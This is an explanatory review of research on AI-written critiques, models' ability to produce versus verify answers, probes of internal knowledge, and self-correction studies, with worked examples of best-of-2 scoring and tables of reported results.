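The team also tested whether they could make critiques quicker to check. They retrained the model to support each critique with a quotation, and gave raters buttons that jumped to the right place in the text. This saved raters a little under a minute per summary but did not help them find more flaws. Simply highlighting the longest strings of words that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

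### Larger models as writers and critics

Critics are only worth developing if they keep up with the models they criticise. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different ability, ranking them by how well each predicted the raters' text after training, because the models had learned from different data and their sizes were not directly comparable. One forum reader noted that the paper did not seem to give the models' parameter counts.

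Self-critique could become harder or easier as models improve, depending on which of two effects is larger. A stronger model should be a better critic, but it also makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be subtler. Raters found something to criticise in more than 85% of the weakest model's summaries but in less than 70% of the strongest model's.

To separate the critic's ability from the quality of the summary, the team had models of different strengths criticise one another's summaries. A given critic wrote helpful critiques less often when a stronger model had written the summary, while stronger critics wrote helpful critiques of the same summaries more often. When one model did both jobs, the improvement in the critic outweighed the improvement in the summaries, so stronger models wrote helpful critiques of their own work more often.

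However, people decided which critiques were helpful, and the assistance test had shown how much people miss. The measured trend covers only flaws that a rater accepts once they are pointed out, so it leaves out any mistakes by a stronger model that neither the critic nor the rater can recognise.

The team could avoid this problem on four artificial tasks, where a program checked both answers and critiques: adding six-digit numbers, 3-SAT, putting words in alphabetical order and answering multiple-choice reading questions. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own wrong answers on these tasks too, but the trend was less consistent. Saunders and colleagues say they have no strong reason to believe the trend is fundamental, and they do not know whether it would survive reinforcement learning on both the writer and the critic. They also measured the gap between the flaws models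 can detect and the flaws they put into words, and found no clear sign that it closes as models get larger.

Raters found critiques from even the best model helpful substantially less often than critiques written by people. That model did better than comparison models trained in the style of InstructGPT, OpenAI's general instruction-following model, although those did surprisingly well for models that hadn't been trained to criticise.

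### Using critiques to revise summaries

The team also gave the critiques back to the model and asked for a revised summary. An improvement alone would not prove that the critique had helped, since a model may do better simply by trying again. They therefore compared several methods, with raters judging each result against the original:

- **Revision with a critique:** the model sees its summary and one critique, either the first it wrote or the one with the highest helpfulness score out of several.
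- **Plain revision:** the model sees its summary and tries to improve it, with no critique.
- **Fresh attempts:** best-of-N with eight new summaries, ranked by the model's own score for flaws.

In the main comparison, the model could also keep the original summary if it scored the original higher. Without this option, it would have to change even a perfect summary, which could only make it worse.

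The weakest models gained little or nothing from any kind of revision, and they did exceptionally badly when the team forced them to act on a critique. The larger models' revised summaries were clearly better than their originals. Revising with a critique seemed to work better than revising without one, but only when the team had selected the best of several critiques, since an average critique added no measurable benefit.

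Selecting a critique takes extra computation that could be used in other ways. Writing eight fresh summaries and keeping the best takes about as much computation as selecting from eight critiques, and it worked about as well. Writing eight revisions without critiques and keeping the best may have worked better than either. The results were noisy, so this ranking is tentative. The former colleague in the forum discussion noted that revised summaries won only about 60% of comparisons with the originals, which he thought too small a margin to settle how good the critiques were.

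The samples show why a critique might add so little. A summary of a cricket tournament named the host city and the three teams but not the winner. The chosen critique was that the summary should name the winner, and the revised summary added that Sri Lanka won. Revision without a critique added the same sentence, so the model could apparently find the omission just by rewriting the summary.

Revising a summary can also introduce a mistake, and raters may still prefer the revised version. One summary described a dispute over protests in Washington and quoted a local Black Lives Matter group, which accused the mayor of trying to appease white liberals while ignoring the group's demands. The critique was that the summary did not mention President Trump's views. The revised version added some of his views but also wrongly attributed the group's accusation to him. A rater ranked this version above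 the original.

In nine of the ten published revision samples, the summary grew longer when the model acted on the best critique. The team chose these samples from cases where raters preferred every revision, so they may not be typical. But raters tend to favour longer answers, and the most common critique was that something was missing. A model can win approval by adding a sentence for each such critique, whether or not the summary needed it. This is harder to do when the critique is that something is false. In one case, the model had answered that a woman donated to charity in China because "She is of Chinese descent". The critique objected that the text did not support this, and the revision dropped the claim.

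### A critic that had only learned to imitate

Saunders and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning for either the summaries or the critiques. This makes their result conservative in one respect, because reinforcement learning had greatly improved InstructGPT on similar tasks, and a critic that only imitates raters is unlikely to write a critique that no rater would have thought of. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained a critic, CriticGPT, with human feedback as its reward.

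Imitation may also explain why raters were not misled more often. The critic copied people who were trying to describe real flaws, and its training did not reward false critiques for sounding convincing. Rewarding critiques that raters mark as helpful would create the same incentive to persuade that RLHF creates for ordinary answers. The near-constant share of valid critiques, 73% against 71%, comes from a critic without that incentive, so a developer would have to measure the share again for a critic trained by reward.

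The team also did not train a new summariser on the aided raters' judgements, which is the step the scheme is meant to support. They named this as a next step. The experiment showed that critiques change what raters report about a summary, but without that training, nobody could say whether the extra flaws raters caught, many of them minor, would have led to better summaries or merely longer ones.

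## Measuring what a model can produce, recognise and explain

A model may fail to point out a flaw in an answer because it does not detect the flaw, or because it partly detects that the answer is poor but cannot explain why. Training in critique-writing could help in the second case but would do little in the first. To tell the two cases apart, Saunders and colleagues measure how well a model writes answers, recognises bad ones and explains what is wrong with them, and they put all three results on one scale.

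### Three scores on one scale

The generator score, G, is the average quality of a single answer. The discriminator score, D, is the average quality of the answers kept when the model answers each question twice and its discriminator picks the one it rates as less likely to be flawed. The critique score, C, is also the average quality of the answers kept from pairs, but here the model writes a critique of each answer. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is kept. An invalid critique counts as no flaw. On the artificial tasks, such as addition, a program made these judgements.

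D and C are therefore both forms of best-of-2, and differ only in what makes the choice. Choosing between two answers to the same question avoids two problems with measuring how often a discriminator is right about single answers. That figure depends on how many of the answers are flawed, which varied a great deal between the team's models. A discriminator can also look accurate by detecting which questions are hard.

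| Gap | Name | What a positive value means |
|---|---|---|
| D − G | Generation-verification gap | The model can improve its output by screening its own answers |
| C − G | Gain from self-critique | People can pick better answers by checking the model's critiques |
| D − C | Discriminator-critique gap | The model detects flaws that its critiques fail to convey |

The last gap matters most to a rater. If it were zero, the model could show a person what was wrong with every answer it recognised as poor. Saunders and colleagues think this might be a substantial step towards trustworthy models, since people could then easily notice misleading answers.

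A negative value of C − G would suggest that the model can write good answers but cannot always explain why a worse one is worse, so raters who depend on its critiques would reward some of the worse answers.

Saunders and colleagues want to improve critiques even where a discriminator still chooses better than they do, because training on the discriminator's verdicts alone has two drawbacks. The discriminator also learns the mistakes in its labels, and on hard tasks those labels may record only a convenient substitute for an outcome that takes years to observe. A bare score also gives people little idea of how the system will behave on new cases.

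### A worked example

Suppose a model gets 60% of answers right and makes two independent attempts at each question. Both attempts will be right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. The choice between them matters only in the remaining 48% of cases, when one is right and the other wrong. A perfect selector would pick the right one in all of these cases and so score 36 + 48 = 84%.

Suppose accuracy reaches 75% when the discriminator chooses and 70% when the choice is based on the critiques. The discriminator must then have chosen correctly in 39 of every 48 mixed pairs (81%), and the critiques must have led to the correct choice in 34 (71%). Choosing at random would get 24 right and leave accuracy at 60%.

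Saunders and colleagues also express such results as win rates, which show how often the selected answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model, with ties counting as half a win. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the conversion is

win rate = (1 + accuracy − G's accuracy) / 2

| What selects the answer | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (G) | 60% | 50% |
| Critiques (C) | 70% | 55% |
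| Discriminator (D) | 75% | 57.5% |
| Perfect selector | 84% | 62% |

Measured in win rates, the generation-verification gap is 7.5 points, the gain from self-critique is 5 and the discriminator-critique gap is 2.5. Because so many comparisons are ties, even a perfect selector would gain only 12 points, of which the critiques provide 5. Since G is always 50% on this scale, researchers can compare the gaps of weak and strong models directly.

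Summaries are rarely just right or wrong, so ties are less common and the ceiling is higher. If the comparison answer is one of the two candidates, a perfect selector will tie with it half the time, when it is the better one, and beat it the other half. Counting a tie as half a win, the selector's win rate is 75%.

### Where critiques fell short of the discriminator

D and C were usually higher than G, except where a model could not do the task at all. Both kinds of selection therefore helped, which supports the claim that models can recognise some errors they failed to avoid.

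Selecting outputs with the discriminator (D) worked better than selecting them with critiques (C) on summaries and 3-SAT, but worse on addition, alphabetical ordering and RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. On summaries, larger models wrote better critiques, but the discriminator's lead stayed roughly constant from the weakest model to the strongest. On the artificial tasks, the gap showed no consistent trend with model size.

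Showing people more critiques narrowed the gap on summaries. When they saw eight critiques of each answer and judged it by the most serious valid one, they chose better than when they saw a single critique, even one the model had picked from eight as the most helpful. They still seemed to fall short of the discriminator.

When critiques guided the choice, picking the best of four answers worked better than picking the best of two, but picking the best of eight may have been worse than picking the best of four. One plausible reason is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer whose flaw the critic misses, and such an answer looks flawless to anyone relying on the critique. The discriminator's choices did not show this decline.

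The results on summaries have a large caveat, because raters judged the quality and raters miss flaws. The discriminator was trained on raters' verdicts, so it could have gained an advantage by predicting which flaws they would overlook. But a truthful critique of an overlooked flaw would count against an answer that raters liked.

A further test avoided most of this problem by using the pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries from the assistance experiment, where the better summary was known in advance. The discriminator also outperformed a method that scored each summary by the helpfulness rating the model gave its own best critique. Generating more critiques improved that method, but its performance seemed to level off below the discriminator's. The helpfulness rating may have favoured nit-picking over serious flaws, so rating severity instead might have worked better.

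### Help from the checker, and clues that no critique could state

C reflects the knowledge of the person who checks the critiques as well as what the model can explain. The critic can make a claim in which it has little confidence, and the checker will reject it if it is false, whereas the discriminator has to decide without that help.

In the worked example, this help could account for the whole critique score. Suppose the critic always reports a flaw in both answers and cannot tell which report is correct. When one answer is right and the other wrong, it identifies the real flaw in the wrong answer 42% of the time. The checker accepts that critique and rejects the false one about the right answer, so the right answer is chosen. In the other 58% of cases, the checker rejects both critiques and picks an answer at random, which is correct half the time. The right answer is therefore chosen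 42% + 29% = 71% of the time, the same as the score in the example.

This is probably why critiques beat the discriminator on addition, ordering and RACE. For RACE, a critique only has to name a question and say which option is correct, and the program rejects every false correction. Saunders and colleagues note that writing such a critique is easier than knowing when one is needed. They suspect that the discriminator would have won on these tasks too if the model had had to judge its own critiques, but they did not test this. They still count the checker's contribution as a real advantage of involving people. Writing a critique may also help the model by giving it space to work through the problem.

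The discriminator has an unfair advantage of its own, because it can use clues that wouldn't be useful in a critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a rater's writing style and have learned that this rater's summaries are often flawed. It could then correctly reject a summary without finding anything wrong with it, whereas a critique saying that the summary reads like the work of a careless author would give a rater nothing to verify.

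Such clues can predict correctness surprisingly well. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write the conclusions of logical arguments, then tried to predict which conclusions were correct. One predictor used the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The other used ten surface features, such as the conclusion's length and whether it looked complete. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the surface features gave a correct conclusion a higher score than an incorrect one about 95% of the time, compared with 82% for the activations. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a predictor could spot many failures without following the argument.

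A persistent discriminator-critique gap is therefore weaker evidence of unstated knowledge than it seems. Part of the gap may come from specific flaws that a better critic could learn to describe, but part may come from statistical cues that don't correspond to any specific flaw.

### Looking for knowledge inside the model

Later researchers have looked for unexpressed knowledge in models' activations. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. Each model produced up to 1,000 different answers to each question, and another language model marked them against the known answer. If the model never produced the right answer, the team added it to the list.

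They then gave every answer three kinds of score. The first was how likely the model was to write the answer, and the second was how likely it was to reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Both used only the model's output. The third came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. To measure knowledge, they compared pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question and calculated how often the correct answer scored higher.

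One question was who produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The list had two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put the correct answer first in three pairs, because the model strongly favoured "BMW". Asking the model to judge each answer raised the number to five. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, although the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

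The same order held on average for all three models and all four types of question. The models judged answers better than they produced them, and the probe beat the best output-based score by a relative 40%. That lead ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

In 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer and gave the known one a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Any measure based on best-of-N, including D and C, misses these cases because a selector can choose only from answers that the model writes. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose from 1,000 attempts, average accuracy rose from 21.2%, for the model's usual answer, to only 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the attempts had always included the right answer.

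### Hidden knowledge or a badly set threshold

Villuri and colleagues argue that much apparently hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half were valid, and a single change had made the other half invalid. The model replied "YES" every time, so it was right half the time and seemed unable to judge validity.

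But when one valid and one invalid conclusion were picked at random, the model favoured "YES" more strongly for the valid one 89% of the time. A probe scored the valid one higher 96% of the time. Most of the information about validity had therefore reached the output, but the model was so biased towards "YES" that differences in the strength of its preference never changed its answer.

Moving the threshold, so that the model's reply counted as "YES" only if its preference for that answer was strong enough, was alone enough to raise accuracy from 50% to 81%. The new threshold was fitted on other arguments. Showing the model four solved examples had almost the same effect, mainly because it also shifted the threshold. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90%, which suggests that the written reasoning helped beyond shifting the threshold.

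The probe's lead shrank from 7.6 percentage points for the smallest model to about 1 point for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Of the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,200 replies, 113 contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Reading its preference between the two answers directly and correcting the threshold raised its accuracy from 85% to 94%.

This supports the decision by Saunders and colleagues to compare two answers instead of judging one. If a model approves every answer, a yes-or-no test doesn't show whether it scores better answers higher. Best-of-2 depends only on which answer scores higher, so an approval threshold set too low doesn't affect the result.

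For the same reason, the threshold cannot explain what Gekhman and colleagues found. They too compared answers to the same question, and one of their output-based scores was the model's probability of replying "True". The probe still did clearly better. The results may differ because their questions were about obscure facts, while the other study's were about whether a conclusion followed from given premises. Both studies used small models, so neither shows how much information the largest models encode but don't express in their answers.

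Probes and corrected thresholds can show that a model has information about a flaw, but, like a discriminator, they give a rater nothing to check.

### Facts that models recognise before they can state them

The generation-verification gap has different causes on different tasks. For 3-SAT, it comes from the computation needed to find a solution. For facts, there is often nothing to compute, and the gap resembles the difference between recalling a name and picking it out of a list. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) studied how this factual gap arises. Verifying a fact usually means choosing between "true" and "false", while stating it means producing the right sequence of tokens from the model's whole vocabulary.

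Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model knows how often a given fact appeared in its training data, so the team invented 150 facts. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten differently worded sentences for each fact. They asked each model to state the fact, confirm the correct answer and reject a wrong one. The training data contained only plain statements of the facts, with no examples of these tests.

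Every model learned to verify the facts before it could state them. At some points in training, a model verified facts well above chance but could state almost none of them. More training usually closed the gap, and larger models closed it faster, but one of the smallest models never closed it. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The gap reappeared when the team trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. A model that can recognise a fact but not state it may therefore have partly learned it or partly forgotten it.

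Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in two flagship models, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3. They asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could usually both state and verify recent, widely reported facts. They could often verify older or more obscure facts but not state them, and they could do neither for the most obscure. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve either ability.

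For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. The first figure is not directly comparable with the other two, because random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the right score.

The best-of-2 method puts them on one scale. If the model judges one correct and one incorrect score independently, it will accept only the correct one in 0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 70% of cases and only the incorrect one in 0.20 × 0.12 ≈ 2%. If it chooses at random in the remaining cases, it will pick the correct score in 84% of such pairs. If it drew two independent answers of its own, each with a 50% chance of being right, half the pairs would contain one correct and one incorrect answer, and selection would raise accuracy from 50% to 25% + 0.84 × 50% = 67%. This is probably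 an overestimate, because the team supplied the incorrect scores, and a model may find its own mistakes harder to reject.

Earlier evidence on facts had been mixed. According to Davidson and colleagues, Song and colleagues measured the gap on several benchmarks in *Mind the Gap* (2024) by having models filter their own answers. They found no gap for Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those facts appeared often enough in the model's training data for it to both state and verify them. That fits the experiments with invented facts, but nobody can confirm it without knowing what the model was trained on.

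### When producing is easier than judging

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023) documented cases of the opposite gap, where models seemed better at generating answers than at verifying them. Davidson and colleagues, who cite the paper, think those tasks differ in kind from recalling facts, but leave open why the gap reverses.

Some tasks, such as adding long numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Explaining a flaw can even be harder than producing good work. Saunders and colleagues give the example of someone who can smile well for a photograph but would struggle to say why another person's smile looks false.

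A reversed gap can also come from the way researchers ask for a verdict. Villuri and colleagues told models to answer "B" if a conclusion followed from its premises and "A" if it did not. With one ordering of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model scored valid conclusions higher than invalid ones only 3% of the time. It separated them almost perfectly but swapped the letters. With "YES" and "NO", the same model was right 93% of the time. Researchers who tried only the letters would have concluded that the model could not judge the conclusions.

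Davidson and colleagues taught models an invented fact, then trained them on a new answer to the same question, such as a different cure for the disease. The models switched to stating the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one, because no training sentence had said that the old one was now wrong. Better wording might not fix this reversal, in which models produce the current answer but fail to reject the outdated one.

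GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this with the weekly Billboard song charts. They rejected a random song from the top ten more reliably than one that had held the given position a week earlier or later.

A critic with this weakness could approve an outdated answer that it would never have written. It might catch the error by answering the question first and comparing the two answers. But when it can recognise a fact and not state it, its own answer would often be wrong, and the comparison could lead it to criticise a correct answer.

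## Models checking their own answers

In the experiments with summaries, a person checked each critique and could reject a false one. In a harder test of self-critique, the model reviews its own answer and decides whether to change it, with no person, tests, tools or hint that something is wrong. In 2023, one team reported that this improved answers of many kinds, while another found that it usually made answers to reasoning problems worse.

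### Large gains, except in mathematics

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, give feedback on it, and rewrite it using the feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The model could repeat the last two steps up to four times. The prompts included examples of useful feedback, which named a particular phrase or line and suggested a change. In one case, the model had written a program that added the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and its feedback was that the loop was slow and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 would give the same result.

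Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | First answer | After self-refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation (share preferred by judges) | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Using every word on a long list (share of words used) | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making programs faster (share of programs improved) | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Maths word problems (share solved) | 92.9% | 93.1% |

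The 49-point gap between the two conversation figures makes the improvement look larger than it is. The two figures add up to 100% for every model in the study, so each appears to be the share of head-to-head comparisons that one version won. Two equally good versions would win 50% each, so the refined reply beat an even split by about 25 points.

Part of the gain also came from trying again. ChatGPT improved 23.9% of programs at the first attempt, 24.8% when it rewrote them without feedback and 27.5% when it wrote specific feedback before rewriting. The feedback contributed more than the rewriting, at least on this task.

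Maths was the exception for all three models, with gains of 0 to 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the feedback step, in which ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. ChatGPT had solved only 74.8% of the problems, so about 25 in every 100 answers were wrong. Since its feedback flagged only six in every 100, it missed at least 19 of those 25.

When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain on maths rose to more than 5 points. The model could evidently correct some errors that it had failed to notice. Tyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*. Being told where an error is helps a model more than being told only that there is one, but in both cases the model relies on an outside source to find the error.

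### Gains that came from an answer key

Other early methods had also reported large gains on reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that two of them, RCI and Reflexion, relied on the answer key. The researchers testing these methods checked the model's answer against the key after each attempt and stopped if it was correct, so the model could correct a wrong answer but had no chance to change a right one.

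Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with the answer key and then without it. Without the key, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy after up to two rounds of review.

| Model and test | First answer | Review with answer key | Review without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths word problems | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
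| GPT-4, maths word problems | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

An answer key can greatly improve a model's accuracy even if the model only guesses. Each common-sense question has five options. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random choice among the options it had not yet tried, it would have fixed a quarter of its original wrong answers in each of two rounds, raising its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. Its actual score with the key was 89.7%, so guessing could have produced nearly all of the apparent self-correction. GPT-4's score with the key was below the 91% it would have reached by guessing.

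Without the key, the result depends on two rates. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, s the share of those that the review spoils, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

new accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

Review improves accuracy only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's starting accuracy, f is its chance of fixing a wrong answer and s is its chance of spoiling a right one. This threshold rises with starting accuracy, so a better model has to be more selective in what it changes. On maths, GPT-3.5 must be about three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and GPT-4 must be 21 times as likely. Using the answer key removes this difficulty because no right answers are spoiled, which makes s zero.

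In one published example, GPT-3.5 had to work out how much Terry spends over 30 days if he eats two yogurts a day and four cost $5. It correctly answered $75, but when prompted to find problems with its answer, it wrongly reported a mistake and abandoned the right answer. In another, a host invites 16 people, a quarter of whom will not come, and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest at $2 each. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent guests twice and answered $18, then corrected this to $24 on review. Across all the maths problems, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. On the common-sense questions, the first round of review cut accuracy to 38.1%, so GPT-3.5 must have dropped at least about half of its right answers.

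The wording of the request explains some of this, since an instruction to "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wording with two other models, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and never saw an improvement over the first answer. With the mildest prompt, GPT-4-Turbo got one fewer question right out of 200 on each test, which is no real evidence of harm, but Llama-2's maths score fell from 62% to 41.5%.

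### Instructions left out of the first prompt

Huang and colleagues also re-examined one of the largest gains reported in *Self-Refine*, on writing sentences that use all of 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt did not make clear that every word had to appear, but the feedback prompt did, by asking the model which words were missing. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from clearer instructions.

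When Huang and colleagues added that instruction to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of the words in a single attempt. The original method had reached 67.0% after seven calls to the model, and 61.1% when they reran it. Self-correcting the better first drafts lowered the score to 75.1%.

Methods that use extra attempts should also be compared with simpler methods that use the same number. Having several copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers before settling on one raised its accuracy on maths from 76.7% to 83.0%, using nine responses per question. Taking the most common of nine independent answers raised it to 88.2%. If a model gets a problem right more often than it makes any particular mistake, its most common answer will tend to be right, and nobody has to recognise an error to find it.

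The two teams disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both found that models from 2023 could not improve their maths by reviewing it, and Huang and colleagues accept that self-correction can work for style or safety, where a model can judge its answer more accurately. A false step in a chain of arithmetic is harder to spot than curtness, which is visible from the text alone, because the chain still looks much like a correct one.

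Similarly, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, questioned whether models can check their own solutions to reasoning and planning problems. Kambhampati's research group also tested models on graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Checking a finished colouring of a network with 20 links takes 20 comparisons, which a short program can make without error. A language model is not guaranteed to make them correctly, so it may fail to verify a solution even when complexity theory classes the task as easy to verify. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), the group proposed letting the model suggest plans and having other software check them.

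### Six models judging their own wrong answers

These experiments used models that are now three years old and measured whether the final answer improved. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly examined models' verdicts on answers. They tested six open models, each with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh conversation, judged whether the proposed answer was correct.

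The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers and, judging by the paper's other figures, roughly 80% of their right ones, so their approval was very weak evidence that an answer was right.

Jin and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to accept a wrong answer when they wrote it themselves. They collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had all six judge every one, without saying which model had written it. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they estimated that all six models had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer when it was their own, by factors of 2.32 to 8.53.

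The odds ratio of 3.17 for the model Qwen3-VL means that its odds of accepting a wrong answer are 3.17 times as high when the answer is its own as when a comparable one comes from another model. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so the probability of acceptance rises by a smaller factor. If Qwen3-VL accepts 50% of other models' wrong answers, its odds of accepting them are 1. Its odds for comparable errors of its own are then 3.17, which is a probability of 3.17 / 4.17 = 76%. If it accepts 80% of other models' errors, the odds rise from 4 to 12.7 and the probability from 80% to 93%.

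A smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers suggests that the models' general tendency to accept their own answers, right or wrong, explains more than half of why they accept their own errors more often. Averaged over the six models, acceptance was 17.6 points higher for a model's own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers, and 10.5 points higher for its own right answers than for others' right answers. The remaining 7 points are specific to errors. That difference was statistically significant for the group, but not for any single model once the researchers corrected for running six tests. The gaps for wrong answers ranged from 6 to 36 points, and the model with the odds ratio of 8.53 had a gap of only 13, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

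A model would show this pattern if it checked an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results, because it would approve whatever it was already inclined to say. Jin and colleagues tested this by hiding the original wrong answer and asking the model to solve the problem again. In 79% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it, and by a stricter count only 8% of the new answers were correct. Most of these errors were therefore not random slips that a second attempt would avoid.

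Marking the relevant region of the image, or cropping the image to that region, also did not make the models reliably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another test, the models judged answers to questions such as whether a marked box lay in the left or right half of the image. Each model judged the same answers three times, once with no extra fact, once with the box's horizontal position, which settles the question, and once with its vertical position, which does not. Even with the horizontal position, only 57% of attempts produced a correct verdict, against 48% with no extra fact and 44% with the vertical position.

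Repeated review lowered accuracy, as it had for Huang and colleagues. The average fell from 41.2% to 38.6% over five rounds of answering and checking. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong at the end but had been approved.

Jin and colleagues got better verdicts by making the check narrower. Their method, MirageCheck, has the model answer the question again without seeing its first answer. If the first answer puts a shadow in the left lung and the new one puts it in the right, the model writes a neutral question about which side the shadow is on. A fresh copy of the model, which sees neither answer, examines the image and records what it finds. A final step matches that record to one of the two answers, with no indication of which came first. MirageCheck accepted 40% of wrong answers, compared with 59% for the best rival method,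 but it also approved only about 62% of right answers, going by the paper's accuracy figures. In the five-round loop, it prevented the decline in accuracy, which ended where it began, at 41.3%.

Medical images may be an unusually hard case. In samples from general image benchmarks, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points less often. All six models are also small, so the results are weak evidence of how often the largest models of 2026 approve their own errors.

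### Training a model to check

Models may check their answers poorly partly because developers rarely train them to do it. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training the same small models on maths. One rewarded the model when its final answer matched the known solution. The other rewarded it only for correctly judging whether one of its own solutions was right. Half of the solutions in each training batch were right and half wrong, so a model that approved everything would earn the reward only half the time.

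For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learning to solve problems brought no matching improvement in judging its own solutions, while learning to judge them did. Chen and colleagues also had the models judge solutions written by a different model, with these results:

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
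| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

In the last row, practice at solving improved the largest of the three models' checking almost as much as practice at checking did, so the claim that practice at solving does not improve checking does not hold for every model. The models in this test checked another model's work, so the test does not show how well the 7-billion-parameter model judged its own, but it makes the result for the smallest model seem less likely to hold generally.

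Training the models to check answers also taught them to solve problems. Across six maths benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% when trained only to check and 38.9% when trained only to solve, and the version trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens. Checking may teach solving because judging a solution requires working through the mathematics. The averages were close, but scores on some benchmarks differed widely. On problems from a 2025 competition, the model trained to check scored 11.7% and the one trained to solve scored 18.1%.

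This does not overturn the 2023 finding, because the method still depends on an answer key. Chen and colleagues used the key during training to mark each verdict, whereas RCI and Reflexion used it while the model was answering. Using a key in training is legitimate, since the trained model can then check new problems without one. But it requires problems with known answers, which are available in maths, while hardly any exist for policy advice.

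The training data also left out every problem that the model got wrong on all its attempts. These problems gave it little to learn from, since there was no correct solution to compare with the wrong ones. The model therefore got practice at spotting only the errors that it makes some of the time, and the medical results suggest that errors made every time can be the majority.

### When self-criticism did as well as criticism by others

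Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, found self-criticism much more useful. GPT-4o labelled images and short texts, and then a critic, either GPT-4o itself or one of five other models, estimated the probability that each label was wrong. People reviewed the labels with the highest estimates and corrected the errors.

One of the datasets was VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images that Jin and colleagues also used, here limited to 940 yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o got about 283 of them wrong, and people had time to review the same number of labels. Reviewing labels picked at random uncovered 85 errors. Picking them based on GPT-4o's criticism of its own labels uncovered 160, and using the other critics uncovered between 149 and 170. After correction, accuracy was 86.9% with self-criticism and 87.9% with the best of the other critics.

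Self-criticism worked less well in some settings. Lin and colleagues report how many correct labels people reviewed needlessly. Readers can use that count and the size of each dataset to estimate how many errors each critic found.

| Labelling task | Errors, and labels reviewed | Found at random | Found by self-criticism | Found by the best other critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology questions | 283 | 85 | 160 | 170 |
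| Emotion in tweets | 586 | 106 | 284 | 287 |
| Car models | 778 | 74 | 184 | 264 |
| Irony in tweets | 967 | 327 | 376 | 512 |

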